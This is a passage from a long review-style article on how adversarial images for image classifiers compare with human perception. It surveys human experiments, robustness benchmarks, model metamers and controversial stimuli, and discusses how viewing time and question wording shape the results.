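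Dujmović and his co-authors then asked people to choose from four labels for each of ten patterns, and varied the wrong labels. When the wrong labels were random, people agreed with the machine 49.8% of the time. Agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance, when the experimenters picked wrong labels that shared some visible feature with the pattern. For example, AlexNet labelled a pattern with a bright orange curve "volcano", and the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp.

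The choice of images mattered just as much. For each of the ten labels, the team found the evolved pattern that people thought looked least like the named object. With these patterns and random alternatives, agreement fell below chance. The team also generated new images that resembled television static, and people couldn't reliably match any of them to its label. When the images were ones that had fooled at least nine out of ten networks, people did well with random alternatives but again fell below chance with similar-looking ones.

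The experimenters chose the alternatives to be confusing, so 28.5% isn't a neutral estimate of agreement. But the network was more than 99% confident in "volcano" with all 1,000 ImageNet labels available, including lighters and lamps. The two sets of results are compatible if people can see that an orange curve fits "volcano" better than most labels without thinking it is a volcano. Zhou and Firestone draw much the same distinction. A cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog, but a classifier has to pick a label, as did the people in these experiments.

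Studies can reduce guessing by letting people decline to answer. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes an untimed labelling task with a "Cannot tell" button beside the ten class labels. Without that button, lucky guesses would count as recognition, which matters most when a perturbation has destroyed nearly all the useful information. Guessing also affects studies of ambiguous images. For *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025), researchers used networks to generate digits that people might read in different ways, then asked "What number is this image?" and accepted only the answers 0 to 9. After exclusions, 246 people had given about 117,000 answers to 20,000 images, or roughly six per image. When people label the same image differently, they may see different digits, or some of them may be guessing.

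### Which omelette looks more like a cat?

Veerabadran and colleagues also tested perturbations as small as those researchers use against networks. People saw two copies of the same photograph, which stayed on the screen until they answered. The photograph might show an omelette, with one copy perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People were asked which copy looked more cat-like, although neither looked anything like a cat. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, write that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

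When no colour value changed by more than 2 steps out of 255, people chose the copy perturbed towards the category named in the question, such as "cat", 52% of the time (a d′ of about 0.07). The experiment could detect such a small preference because 389 people each answered 96 questions, not counting attention checks. If a quarter of those questions used the smallest perturbation, there were about 9,300 such answers, and chance alone would rarely move their average by more than one percentage point. The preference grew with the size of the perturbation, and was between 5 and 7 points above chance when averaged over limits of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. A network not used to design the perturbations made the corresponding choice 85% of the time at the smallest size.

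The omelette experiment is the most convincing of the three because it rules out explanations that the other two leave open. In one of those, people compared two copies of a cat photograph, one altered to be more cat-like to the networks and the other less so, and they might simply have picked the sharper copy. In the other, people compared a copy containing a perturbation with a copy containing its mirror image. The unmirrored copies looked more distorted, although a control experiment suggested that people weren't choosing on that basis. The omelette experiment used the same pairs of images to ask about cats in some blocks and trucks in others. Someone who always picked the sharper or more distorted copy would give the same answer to both questions and score 50% overall. The remaining weakness is that people may interpret such an odd question in different ways.

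People's choices depended on the question, so the two copies were not metamers under these conditions. But the difference had little effect on what people called the object. In a separate test with single images, they made relatively few mistakes even when the perturbation reached 16 steps.

The type of network used to make the perturbations also mattered. Veerabadran and his co-authors compared convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image, with self-attention networks, which can combine information from distant parts of the image at every stage. When people had to choose between two perturbations aimed at the same category, one from each type of network, they usually thought the one from the self-attention network looked more like that category. The perturbations from self-attention networks also followed edges more closely.

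### Changing which animal people report

The largest effects on people's judgements come from images designed using networks that are hard to fool. In adversarial training, researchers perturb the training images to mislead the network and then train it to give the right label anyway. Changing such a network's answer takes a larger perturbation, and the result often looks meaningful to people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used these "robustified" networks to design perturbations meant to change people's judgements.

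The budget limited the total change to an image rather than the change to each colour value. The total was measured by the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the colour values. Each image had 150,528 colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, so an ℓ2 norm of 30 means a typical change of 30/√150,528, or 0.077, per value. That is about 20 steps on a 0–255 scale.

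Whether that change is small depends on what it is compared with. Gaziv and colleagues put the typical distance between two natural photographs at about 130 and note that attacks on networks usually stay within 3. Even if an attacker changed every value by the full 4/255 that the ImageNet benchmark allows, the distance would be only about 6.

Each photograph appeared at the centre of gaze for 200 milliseconds, with no noise afterwards. People then chose from nine kinds of animal, with no time limit. With a perturbation of size 30 from a robustified network, about 90% of answers did not name the original animal. When the perturbation was aimed at a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected by chance.

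Perturbations of the same size from ordinary networks had almost no effect, and blending in a photograph of the target animal up to the same limit had almost none either. Random noise of size 30 raised errors only from 11.6% to 13.4%, according to the supplement to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*. People were still less sensitive than the robustified networks. Perturbations had to be about twice as large to change people's answers as often as they changed those of a second, separately trained network of the same type.

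The short viewing time doesn't seem to explain the result. In a version described in the supplement, with perturbations of size 20 and viewing times of up to 800 milliseconds, people's answers changed about as often as they had at 200 milliseconds.

Some of the effect may arise because people could name only one animal, even though some pictures probably contained recognisable features of two. When the researchers aimed a perturbation at two animals at once, answers tended to split between the two. Someone who saw both a dog and something crab-like had to choose, so an answer of "crab" doesn't show that they could no longer see the dog.

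### Neurons in monkeys

Experiments in monkeys can measure what a perturbation does inside the visual system. Veerabadran and colleagues describe an early example by Yuan and co-workers, who built a model of face-selective neurons in macaques and used it to alter images towards a chosen category. Monkeys and people shifted their answers in the predicted direction, but the alterations were easy to see.

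Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, succeeded with much subtler changes. They recorded from small groups of sites, usually about ten, in three macaques' inferior temporal cortex, which supports object recognition. On the first day, they measured how each site responded to thousands of photographs. Overnight, they fitted a robustified network to those responses and used it to design perturbations that should make chosen sites more active without affecting the others. They tested the perturbed photographs the next day.

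In one example, unaltered photographs produced between 54 and 294 spikes per second at the target site, and the perturbed ones produced 514 on average. In experiments that targeted combinations of sites, activity typically moved in the intended direction by 2.7 times the standard deviation of the responses to ordinary photographs, about two and a half times the unintended change. The method worked about as well when the monkeys saw eight views of a scene in sequence, each for 180 milliseconds, to imitate how people and monkeys look around.

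The perturbations looked nearly imperceptible to the researchers. They suggest that many different states of the inferior temporal cortex may correspond to the same percept. If so, a perturbation can greatly change how the cortex encodes an image without changing how anyone judges it. But the team didn't ask monkeys or people to judge the images, so the experiment doesn't show whether the perturbations affect behaviour.

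### Why time and wording matter

The table compares the human experiments by viewing condition. "Steps" are out of 255.

| Experiment | Viewing time | Question | Size of change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | 63–71 ms, then noise | Cat or dog? (and similar pairs) | Up to 32 steps | 4–9 points more errors than with flipped perturbations |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, single image | No limit | Cat or dog? | Up to 32 steps | 13.5% errors, against 8.9% when flipped |
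| Zhou and Firestone | No limit | Which of two labels did the machine give? | No original object | 74% agreement (chance 50%) |
| Dujmović and colleagues | No limit | Which of four similar labels fits? | No original object | 28.5% agreement (chance 25%) |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, pairs | No limit | Which image is more cat-like? | Up to 2 steps | 52% chose as predicted (chance 50%) |
| Gaziv and colleagues | 200 ms, no noise | Which of nine animals? | ℓ2 distance of 30 | About 90% no longer named the original; 60% named the target |

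Time pressure and the pair question probably both reveal weak effects because they leave viewers closer to undecided, where a small change in the evidence alters more answers. Suppose the evidence that a picture shows a dog varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1, the viewer answers "cat" whenever it falls below zero, and a perturbation lowers its average by 0.3. If the viewer gets a good look and the average starts at 3, the perturbation raises errors from 0.1% to 0.3%, which hardly any experiment would detect. If the viewer gets only a glimpse and the average starts at 1, errors rise from 16% to 24%.

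With the two omelettes, nothing in the original photograph favours either copy, so the evidence starts at zero. The same push of 0.3 would move choices from 50% to 62%, and a push of 0.05 would produce the 52% that Veerabadran and his co-authors found. Brief viewing and the pair question both leave people close to undecided, where a small push changes more answers. Zhou and Firestone's digit question did something similar by ruling out the obvious answer. A perturbation can therefore change more of a hurried person's answers without affecting their visual system more strongly than a careful person's.

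By this reasoning, the effect should almost vanish when people can study a single photograph, but it didn't in the untimed cat and dog task. One possible reason is that some participants didn't look carefully. Even with flipped perturbations, participants chose the wrong animal 8.9% of the time, which seems high for people who could look as long as they wanted.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found that adversarial images changed people's answers when they were asked to name an animal, even when the images were shown for 800 milliseconds. Neither time pressure nor an unusual question therefore explains most of the effect. It depended on the kind of network that generated the perturbation, since people ignored changes of the same size from ordinary networks.

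In the other experiments with a recognisable object, people who could look for as long as they liked usually still named it. They correctly identified 86.5% of the cats and dogs with upright perturbations, and made few mistakes with single images when the limit was 16 steps. The perturbations from robustified networks are the clear exception, but nobody in that study had more than 800 milliseconds to look. We don't know whether a careful observer would still call the picture a dog, which affects whether a network that classifies it as a crab has made a mistake.

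## Which human observer do robustness benchmarks use?

RobustBench scores a network's answer to a perturbed image against the label of the original photograph. Croce and colleagues did not ask anyone whether that label still fits after the attack. If a careful observer would also call a perturbed photograph of a dog a crab, a network that answers "crab" has labelled it as well as anyone could, but RobustBench would still mark the answer wrong.

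Other benchmarks do collect human judgments, but under very different conditions. One shows each image for a fifth of a second, others let people look for as long as they like, and one trains people beforehand to spot altered images.

### A pixel limit instead of a person

RobustBench runs four attacks on each network in sequence, and each later attack targets only the images the network has labelled correctly so far. The limit is 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in 10 and 100 categories. A network succeeds on an image if it gives the original label under all four attacks.

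Croce and colleagues took these limits on perturbation size from earlier researchers, who had set them so that an image's correct label should stay the same. The score includes no human answers, so the viewing condition can't change it and matters only for judging whether the score is fair.

Whether people notice the changes is a separate question, and the evidence at 4/255 conflicts. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey in which 330 people, after seeing examples, judged whether pictures of birds were perturbed. They correctly identified most of the images perturbed by 4/255 and more than 80% of those perturbed by 8/255.

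In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers viewed pairs of face photographs side by side and said which one was perturbed, or that the two were the same. At 4/255 they were right 35% of the time, which the paper treats as chance for three options. But the photographs always differed, so "the same" was never correct. Volunteers who gave that answer for half of the pairs and picked the right photograph in 70% of the others would also score 35%, even though they could often see the difference. The surveys also used different pictures and perturbation methods, so a change of 4/255 could be visible on a bird and invisible on a face.

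### When people get the label wrong too

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues checked whether attacked images still fit their original labels. They trained a network that correctly labelled 73.71% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under attack, a record at the time. Three members of the team then labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong, as well as the unperturbed versions. They worked at home or in the office over several days, chose from the ten categories and rated their confidence as low or high.

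On average, the three people correctly labelled 64% of the attacked images they were tested on. If they had also labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked set would have been 90.46%.

The team counted an attacked image as valid if one person confidently gave the original label, or if at least two of four observers, one of which was OpenAI's GPT-4, gave it. That left 727 invalid images. Some showed nothing recognisable, but for 39% of the 727, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. A network could label those images "correctly" only by disagreeing with most of the people, so perfect robust accuracy is the wrong goal for this benchmark. Bartoldson and colleagues propose excluding the invalid images, which raises their network's score to 79.49% and their estimate for people to 96.46%.

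*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports a less formal example. An attack within 8/255 changed a network's answer from "house" to "road". People at a lecture who saw such images with a short list of labels agreed with the attacker's label. However, Dujmović and his co-authors varied the alternatives and found that a short list makes agreement easier.

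The 90% estimate for people is rough. Their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the unperturbed ones, which implies that they mislabelled between 11% and 15% of the unperturbed images. Roughly a third of their errors may therefore come from photographs that are hard to recognise at 32 pixels even without an attack. All three people also worked on the project and knew which images were perturbed. They could look for as long as they liked. A time limit would probably lower their score, but the team didn't test one.

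Even with a better estimate, RobustBench wouldn't have a fixed human score, because it makes new attacked images for every network. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found that perturbations from robustified networks change people's answers far more than those from ordinary networks. As networks become harder to fool, people may misread more of the images that still fool the networks, so the highest score worth aiming for may fall.

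Bartoldson and colleagues say that other benchmarks need similar checks. The problem is probably smaller for ImageNet, where the 4/255 limit allows only much smaller perturbations than those Gaziv and colleagues used to change most people's answers.

### A fifth of a second or no limit

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) went beyond checking labels to test how closely networks behave like people. They used distortions such as noise, blur and silhouettes, which were not designed to fool a particular network. Ninety people took part in a darkened room, with four to ten assigned to each of 17 sets of images. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and the person chose one of 16 categories, such as "chair" or "dog".

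The short display was meant to make the comparison fair to the networks. Many image classifiers pass information in one direction, from image to label, whereas the brain also sends signals back from later areas to earlier ones. Showing an image briefly and following it with noise limits how much this feedback can help. Under these conditions, the best networks matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the 17 sets. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that people might do better with more time, but they didn't test this, so their results don't show how networks compare with people who have time to look carefully.

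More time could also change how human-like a network appears. One of the benchmark's measures is error consistency, which shows whether a network and a person make mistakes on the same images more often than chance would predict:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A network and a person agree on an image when both are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is how often they would agree if their mistakes were unrelated, and κ measures agreement beyond that level. Suppose a network mislabels 20 images out of 100, and a hurried person also mislabels 20, including 12 of the same ones. They agree on 84 images, compared with 68 expected by chance, so κ is 0.5. With more time, the person mislabels only five, all of which the network also gets wrong. They now agree on 85 images, but 77 are expected by chance, so κ falls to 0.35. The network appears less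 human-like even though none of its answers have changed.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) removed the time limit in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. They compared 36 networks to test whether training on more images makes networks harder to fool. They also asked six people to label photographs under a semi-transparent geometric pattern, using ten visually distinct categories. There were 25 images at each of four difficulty levels, from no pattern to a dense one, and people averaged above 93% at every level. The networks in this comparison often did much worse, starting with the faintest pattern, except for one that the team had trained on images with similar patterns.

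This is good evidence that the pattern leaves the objects recognisable to people with plenty of time, but weaker evidence about how recognition changes as the pattern gets denser. Six people and 25 images give at most 150 answers per level, and choosing between the categories is easy enough to keep scores near the maximum, so more time could hardly raise them. A 200-millisecond display might lower them, especially with the densest pattern, but the experiment did not test this.

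Networks beat people who had 200 milliseconds in one study and lost to people who had unlimited time in the other, but the studies also used different distortions, categories and networks, so viewing time alone can't explain the contrast. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* summarises other comparisons as generally finding systematic differences between people and models both with and without a time limit. This suggests that extra time doesn't eliminate the differences, but it doesn't show how much extra time would change a benchmark's score.

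### Observers who expect tampering

Some attackers ignore pixel limits. They might recolour a wall, for example, because walls come in many colours and a viewer may not suspect anything. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) provide a protocol for testing whether people notice such "unrestricted" changes. They used it to test six attacks with 346 people online.

Participants saw one image at a time and rated it from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Each person rated 50 altered and 50 unaltered photographs, plus six images used as attention checks. An attack passes if the average rating of its altered images is within 0.2 points of the average for the unaltered photographs.

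Fazlija and colleagues use an equivalence test, in which an attack passes only if the data rule out a difference of more than 0.2 between the averages. Failing to find a significant difference isn't enough to pass, because a small experiment can miss a large difference.

All six attacks failed by a wide margin. Images altered by AdvPP, the least noticeable attack, had an average rating of −0.52, compared with 0.59 for the unaltered photographs. For Natural Color Fool, the most noticeable, the averages were −1.69 and 1.03. The attacks had to fool an adversarially trained network, which may have required cruder changes than fooling an ordinary one.

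These observers were unusually alert to alterations because, before the main task, they had read about common ways to alter images and had to pick out altered ones in practice pairs. Fazlija and colleagues did not test people scrolling past the same pictures, who would probably notice less, or people who could compare each picture with the original, who would notice more.

Their data do suggest that the other images in a session affect people's judgements. The unaltered photographs came from the same collection in every experiment, but their average rating was 1.03 when shown with Natural Color Fool's garish colours and 0.59 when shown with AdvPP's subtler changes. Different people took part in the two experiments, but Fazlija and colleagues attribute the lower rating to subtle alterations making people doubt real photographs too. The 0.44 gap is more than twice the largest difference allowed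 for an attack to pass.

SCOOTER's definition of a successful attack also requires people to give the altered image its original label, but the ratings don't measure this. A person can notice that a lizard is an unnatural red and still recognise it as a lizard. An attack might also produce a convincing photograph of something else. One of the six attacks, ACA, makes new images that only vaguely resemble the originals.

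### Matching the observer to the claim

The table sets out the viewing conditions. For RobustBench, the question and the pass mark apply to the network.

| Benchmark or study | Viewing time | Gaze control | Image size | Question asked | People | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBench (Croce and colleagues) | Unspecified | Unspecified | 32 × 32 pixels for CIFAR; varies by network for ImageNet | Which category? | None | The network keeps the original label under every attack tried |
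| Geirhos and colleagues | 200 ms, then noise | Image at screen centre | 3° × 3° | Which of 16 categories? | 90 (4–10 per set) | No pass mark; networks rank higher the closer their accuracy and errors are to people's |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | No limit | None | 32 × 32 pixels; display size uncontrolled | Which of 10 categories, and how confident? | 3, plus GPT-4 | One confident person or any two observers give the original label |
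| Zimmerli and colleagues | No limit | None | ImageNet photographs; no set visual angle | Which of 10 categories? | 6 | The person gives the original label |
| SCOOTER (Fazlija and colleagues) | Self-paced | None | ImageNet photographs; size varies with the participant's screen | How real or modified does it look? | 346 | Average ratings of altered and unaltered images differ by no more than 0.2 |

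In all the human experiments, people could look straight at the image, so their scores don't reflect the large changes that people miss in peripheral vision. Moving the images away from the centre of gaze would almost certainly lower people's scores, but none of these studies tested this.

RobustBench needs only a stable label, and a careful observer is the natural person to check it. If that observer still sees a horse, a network that outputs "deer" is wrong, even if a hurried person would make the same mistake. Bartoldson and colleagues came close to this standard, though with only three people. Zimmerli and colleagues also had people check that labels still fit, but then drew conclusions about the gap between human and machine vision. Those conclusions apply to people with unlimited time choosing among ten easy categories.

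A network that sees as people do has to share their mistakes as well as their correct answers, and those mistakes depend on the viewing condition. The error consistency scores that Geirhos and colleagues report therefore measure similarity to people who saw each image for 200 milliseconds, and SCOOTER's results apply to people looking for signs of tampering.

A network can do well on stable labels without becoming more human-like. Geirhos and colleagues tested five networks with increasing amounts of adversarial training and found that more of it made them worse at handling random distortions. Rotating the image by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%. Reznik and colleagues found that even when people had no time limit, robust classifiers agreed with people less than people agreed with one another.

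## Is the gap between models and people larger than the differences among people?

People differ in what they see, and one person's answers change with where they look, how long they look and what the question is. One could still argue that today's models fail to match human vision because their answers fall outside the whole range of human answers. This argument doesn't require deciding which person is right, but it holds only if models differ from people by more than people differ from one another. A test therefore has to measure both differences on the same images.

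### Metamers made from a neural network

An image classifier processes a picture in stages, each working on the output of the one before. Researchers make metamers for a network much as they do for a pooling model, but they adjust the noise until it produces the same responses as a photograph at a chosen stage of the network. If the network passes information in only one direction, every later stage must also respond to the two images in nearly the same way, so the network gives them the same label.

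Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019), in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, made image and sound metamers from vision and hearing networks. People could recognise those from early stages but not those from the deepest stages. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, extended the test to many more networks.

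They asked people what the metamer showed and didn't require it to look identical to the photograph, because a network trained only to name objects can ignore changes that people see, such as the dog being mirrored. If a network ignores only what people also ignore when they name objects, people should give the metamer the same name as the photograph.

Each image appeared for 300 milliseconds at the centre of the screen, followed by a noise pattern, and people chose from 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6% of the time. About 20 people took part in each experiment. Their accuracy fell from stage to stage and was close to chance by the last stages, where many of the metamers looked like noise. People recognised about 89% of ordinary photographs in a laboratory pilot of the same task, and did at least as well online, so the short display doesn't explain the fall in accuracy.

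The hearing experiments had the same outcome. People heard two seconds of speech and picked the middle word from a list of 793. They did worse with metamers from later network stages, which sounded like noise. Metamers from the final stages were no easier for people to recognize when the networks were trained without labels or trained to rely less on texture. Three of the first five vision networks ranked in the top four on a benchmark for predicting neural responses, so a network can predict brain activity comparatively well and still have invariances that people lack.

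### What adversarial training improves

Adversarial training generally made the late-stage metamers easier for people to recognise, in both vision and hearing. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not. People still recognised these metamers less well than natural images and sounds. Feather and colleagues note that people choosing among 16 categories can beat chance even with badly distorted pictures.

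Among 25 adversarially trained vision networks, the ones that were harder to fool did not have reliably more recognisable metamers (correlation 0.31, P = 0.099). Robustness requires a network to keep its label when a change makes no difference to people, whereas the metamer test requires people to keep theirs when a change makes no difference to the network. A network that labelled every image "dog" would never mislabel a photograph of a dog, however it was altered, but its metamers for that photograph would include every other image.

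Two modified versions of AlexNet were equally hard to fool with adversarial images, but people found one network's metamers much easier to recognise than the other's. The network with the more recognisable metamers smooths its signals before discarding detail, and the other begins with a stage modelled on V1.

### Invariances that belong to one network

Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. The others usually failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet50, a widely used classifier. Across networks and stages, people recognised a metamer about as well as the other networks did. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems peculiar to that network, since other networks learned the same task without ignoring it. Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable to both people and other networks, which suggests it removes some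 of these peculiarities.

*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this interpretation. When an image must match the responses of several networks, even late-stage metamers can look natural and recognisable, presumably because the other networks constrain the features that any one network is insensitive to.

Individual people might also have peculiar invariances. Feather and colleagues can't test this directly, because making a metamer requires access to a system's internal responses. They argue that such invariances aren't inevitable, since changes to a network's training or design can reduce them, but this shows only that people could be free of them. Another approach is to check how far people agree about images on which networks disagree.

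### Images that divide two networks

Reznik and colleagues did this with controversial stimuli, which are images optimised so that two models confidently give them different labels. Earlier researchers made such images by adjusting pixels directly, but when both models were robust, people often couldn't recognise anything in them. Reznik and colleagues instead searched the output of an image generator trained on ImageNet, which tends to produce object-like forms.

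Suppose the first network should see a lion and the second a race car. Let f be the probability that the first network gives to "lion", and g the probability that the second gives to "race car". The search minimises

−log f − log g

This approaches zero only when each network assigns a probability near 1 to a different answer. Each search tried 22 images per round for up to 500 rounds, basing each new round on the settings that had worked best.

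The team used four adversarially trained networks and eight categories. The networks form six pairs, and each pair can be assigned two different categories in 56 ways. The team kept three images for each combination, or 1,008 in total. Sixty people judged 168 images each, with no time limit, so ten people saw each image. They chose between the two networks' labels, without knowing where the labels came from, and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

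| Who or what predicts a person's answer | Images | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four networks | Made to divide it from another network | 48.6–51.3% |
| One of the four networks | Made with the other three networks | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other robust networks | All | 67.3% on average |
| Another person | All | 81.3% |
| Majority of the nine other people | All | 85.9% |

The last row gives a noise ceiling, the best agreement with individual people that a model could reach. Because people disagree about some images, no single set of answers can match everyone. If eight out of ten people see a lion, a model that answers "lion" agrees with 80% of them, which is the highest agreement possible for that image.

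Reznik and colleagues calculated two bounds on the ceiling. For the lower bound, they predicted each person's answer from the majority of the other nine. This slightly underestimates the ceiling, because when ten people split evenly, most of the other nine always disagree with the person being predicted. For the upper bound, they included the person's own answer in the vote, which slightly overestimates the ceiling. Across all images, the bounds were 85.9% and 88.1%. For the images that targeted each of the four networks, the lower bound was between 85.0% and 86.8%.

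### Did the design force the networks to fail?

The scores near 50% are weaker evidence against the networks than they seem, because the design guarantees part of that result. The two networks always chose opposite labels, so every answer a person gave matched exactly one of them. The four scores in the first row therefore had to average about 50%, however human-like the networks were.

The design didn't require every network to be close to 50%, though. Reznik and colleagues showed this by simulating people whose preferences came from one of the networks, with enough variability to reproduce the disagreement among real people. That network agreed with the simulated people 85.5–87.9% of the time, and the other three would have had to average about 38%. With real people, no network stood out like this, even on images that all ten people labelled identically or answers that people marked as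 certain. When the scoring took confidence into account, the two convolutional networks did slightly better than chance but remained far below the ceiling.

The 17 other networks provide a better estimate of the gap, because the images weren't made to mislead them and their scores didn't have to average 50%. They came from RobustBench, and the team excluded close relatives of the original four. All 17 agreed with people less often than people agreed with one another, at rates from 60.7% to 73.2%. On average, their agreement with people was 14.0 percentage points lower than the agreement between two people (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0).

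Here too, networks that were harder to fool weren't reliably closer to people. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training constrains a network's answers only near its training photographs, and the test images needn't resemble any photograph.

The comparison still favours people in one respect, because the team chose images that divided robust networks, not images that divided people. Other robust networks with similar designs and training may share some of the same weaknesses. The 14-point gap therefore applies to images selected to be difficult for networks, and may be much smaller for ordinary photographs.

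Offering only two answers also affects both agreement between people and agreement between people and networks. A person who saw a furry lump with wheels had to call it a lion or a race car, but might have called it neither if asked to name it freely. Allowing "neither" as an answer could lower both scores, so it's unclear whether the gap would grow or shrink.

### Counting dimensions

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) argue in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that the mismatch is far larger than such percentages suggest. They take all the images that a network labels as, for example, "cat" with more than 90% confidence, and estimate how many dimensions this set has.

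A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 colour values, so it corresponds to a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. To sample the network's "cats", Salvatore and colleagues start from random noise and adjust it until the network's confidence passes 90%, then repeat the process from new noise. They measure how widely the samples spread with a quantity called the participation ratio:

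dimension = (Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²

Here λⱼ is the variance of the samples along direction j. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the result is 10.

The participation ratio, an estimate of dimension, was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard network trained on CIFAR-10, about 250 for the most robust networks, and about 10 for the photographs in a CIFAR-10 category. With ImageNet's larger pictures, it was more than 130,000 for a standard network and about 20 for the photographs. Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch exponential because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

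They think this explains adversarial examples. A sheet stretched across a room is usually closer to a fly than a thread would be, because the sheet extends in more dimensions. Similarly, if a network's set of "cats" extends in nearly every direction, almost any image is close to it, and an attacker can move the image into the set with only a small change. In a simplified geometric model, the average squared distance from a random image to such a set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the set grows from a few dimensions to all 3,072.

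Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had sets with fewer dimensions. That fits the theory, but adversarial training might reduce both dimension and vulnerability without one causing the other.

The human side of the comparison is much weaker. Salvatore and colleagues tested no people and instead used photographs from CIFAR-10, ImageNet and LSUN, a collection of scenes, to represent the images that people recognise. But people would also recognise a cat in a line drawing, as a silhouette or behind television static. The network's samples could be any image that passed the confidence test, whereas the human samples were limited to photographs from these datasets.

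An estimate of 10 is therefore probably too low. As a rough illustration, if we add random static to the CIFAR-10 photographs, as strong as the variation among them, the participation ratio rises from 10 to about 40. This is still well below 250, so static alone wouldn't close the gap with the most robust networks, even if people could recognise every picture through it. We don't know how much drawings and other kinds of image would add.

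### How different are people?

If every person has weaknesses like those of the networks, finding them would take a separate search for each person. Each run of Reznik and colleagues' search could test 11,000 images. Their participants made about 200 judgements in 20 minutes, so at that rate a person would need about 18 hours to judge the images for one run. The person's answers would also be much coarser than a network's probabilities.

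A partial solution is to train a network to imitate one person and run the search on the network. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, 18 people each labelled about 500 images of ambiguous handwritten digits. The researchers tuned a separate network to each person's answers, then generated new digits meant to make a specific pair of people disagree, for example with one reading a 3 and the other a 5. The share of images that split the pair between the two intended digits was only about 3 percentage points higher than in the first set. But when a pair did split, each person gave the answer intended for them about 12 points more often than before.

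People's disagreements are therefore partly predictable, not just lapses or guesses, but the consistent differences between individuals seem modest. In the larger group of 246 people, training the networks on everyone's answers improved their predictions by about 20 points, and further training on one person's answers added about 5. The networks may have missed some consistent differences because they had fewer than 500 answers per person.

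In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) searched directly for the limits of each person's perception. They used a robust network to choose ways of altering a photograph, and generated new versions during the experiment. They made the next change smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after a mistake, which led to a threshold at which the observer could tell the altered photograph from the original 70.7% of the time. Eight people did this with pictures 4°, 8° and 12° from the centre of gaze, while an eye tracker checked where they were looking.

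For changes based on the network's early and middle stages, moving the picture from 4° to 12° raised the average threshold by about 40%. The standard deviation between people at 4° was about 20% of the average, and part of that must be measurement error, so where people looked probably affected thresholds more than differences between people did. For changes based on a late stage, the increase and the standard deviation were both about 13%. A range of human answers that covers many people but only one viewing condition may therefore be too narrow.

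### Would the gap survive a different viewing condition?

People's failure to recognise late-stage metamers from standard networks is the result least likely to depend on viewing conditions. These images look like static, so more time is unlikely to reveal a chair in one, and moving it into peripheral vision would hardly help. The gap between models and people would close only under conditions so poor that people couldn't recognise the original photographs either. People's scores for metamers from adversarially trained networks are more likely to change, because those images contain recognisable parts that a longer look might help people interpret.

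The scores for the four targeted networks would still average 50% under any viewing condition. One network might match people's first impressions better than the others, but Reznik and colleagues only tested people who had unlimited time.

The 14-point gap could shrink or even disappear without any change in the networks. Suppose a very brief display turned 45% of people's answers into coin flips. This would reduce agreement between two people more than agreement between a network and a person, because both people would sometimes guess, while the network's answers wouldn't change. Agreement between two people would fall from 81.3% to 59.5%, and agreement between a network and a person would fall from 67.3% to the same 59.5%, so by this measure the network would look like a typical observer.

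The noise ceiling is less misleading. In the same example, random guesses would cancel out in a large group, so the group's majority answer would still predict individual answers about 70% of the time. The networks would remain about ten points below that. Haste could also change people's answers systematically, for instance by making them rely more on coarse shapes. This calculation can't show whether that would bring them closer to the networks. To find out, researchers would need to show the 1,008 images briefly and in peripheral vision, and measure agreement among people again under each condition.

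## When is a perturbation adversarial and when is it benign?

If someone alters the photograph of the dog and a network then labels it a crab, most researchers would call the alteration adversarial. They could mean any of four things: that it stays within a set limit on pixel changes, that people can't see it, that people still call the picture a dog, or that an attacker made it to cause an error. All four definitions fit the textbook case, a faint pattern that an attacker adds to a clear photograph. Other alterations meet some of the definitions but not others, partly because what people see and what they call a picture both depend on the viewing condition.

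### Four definitions

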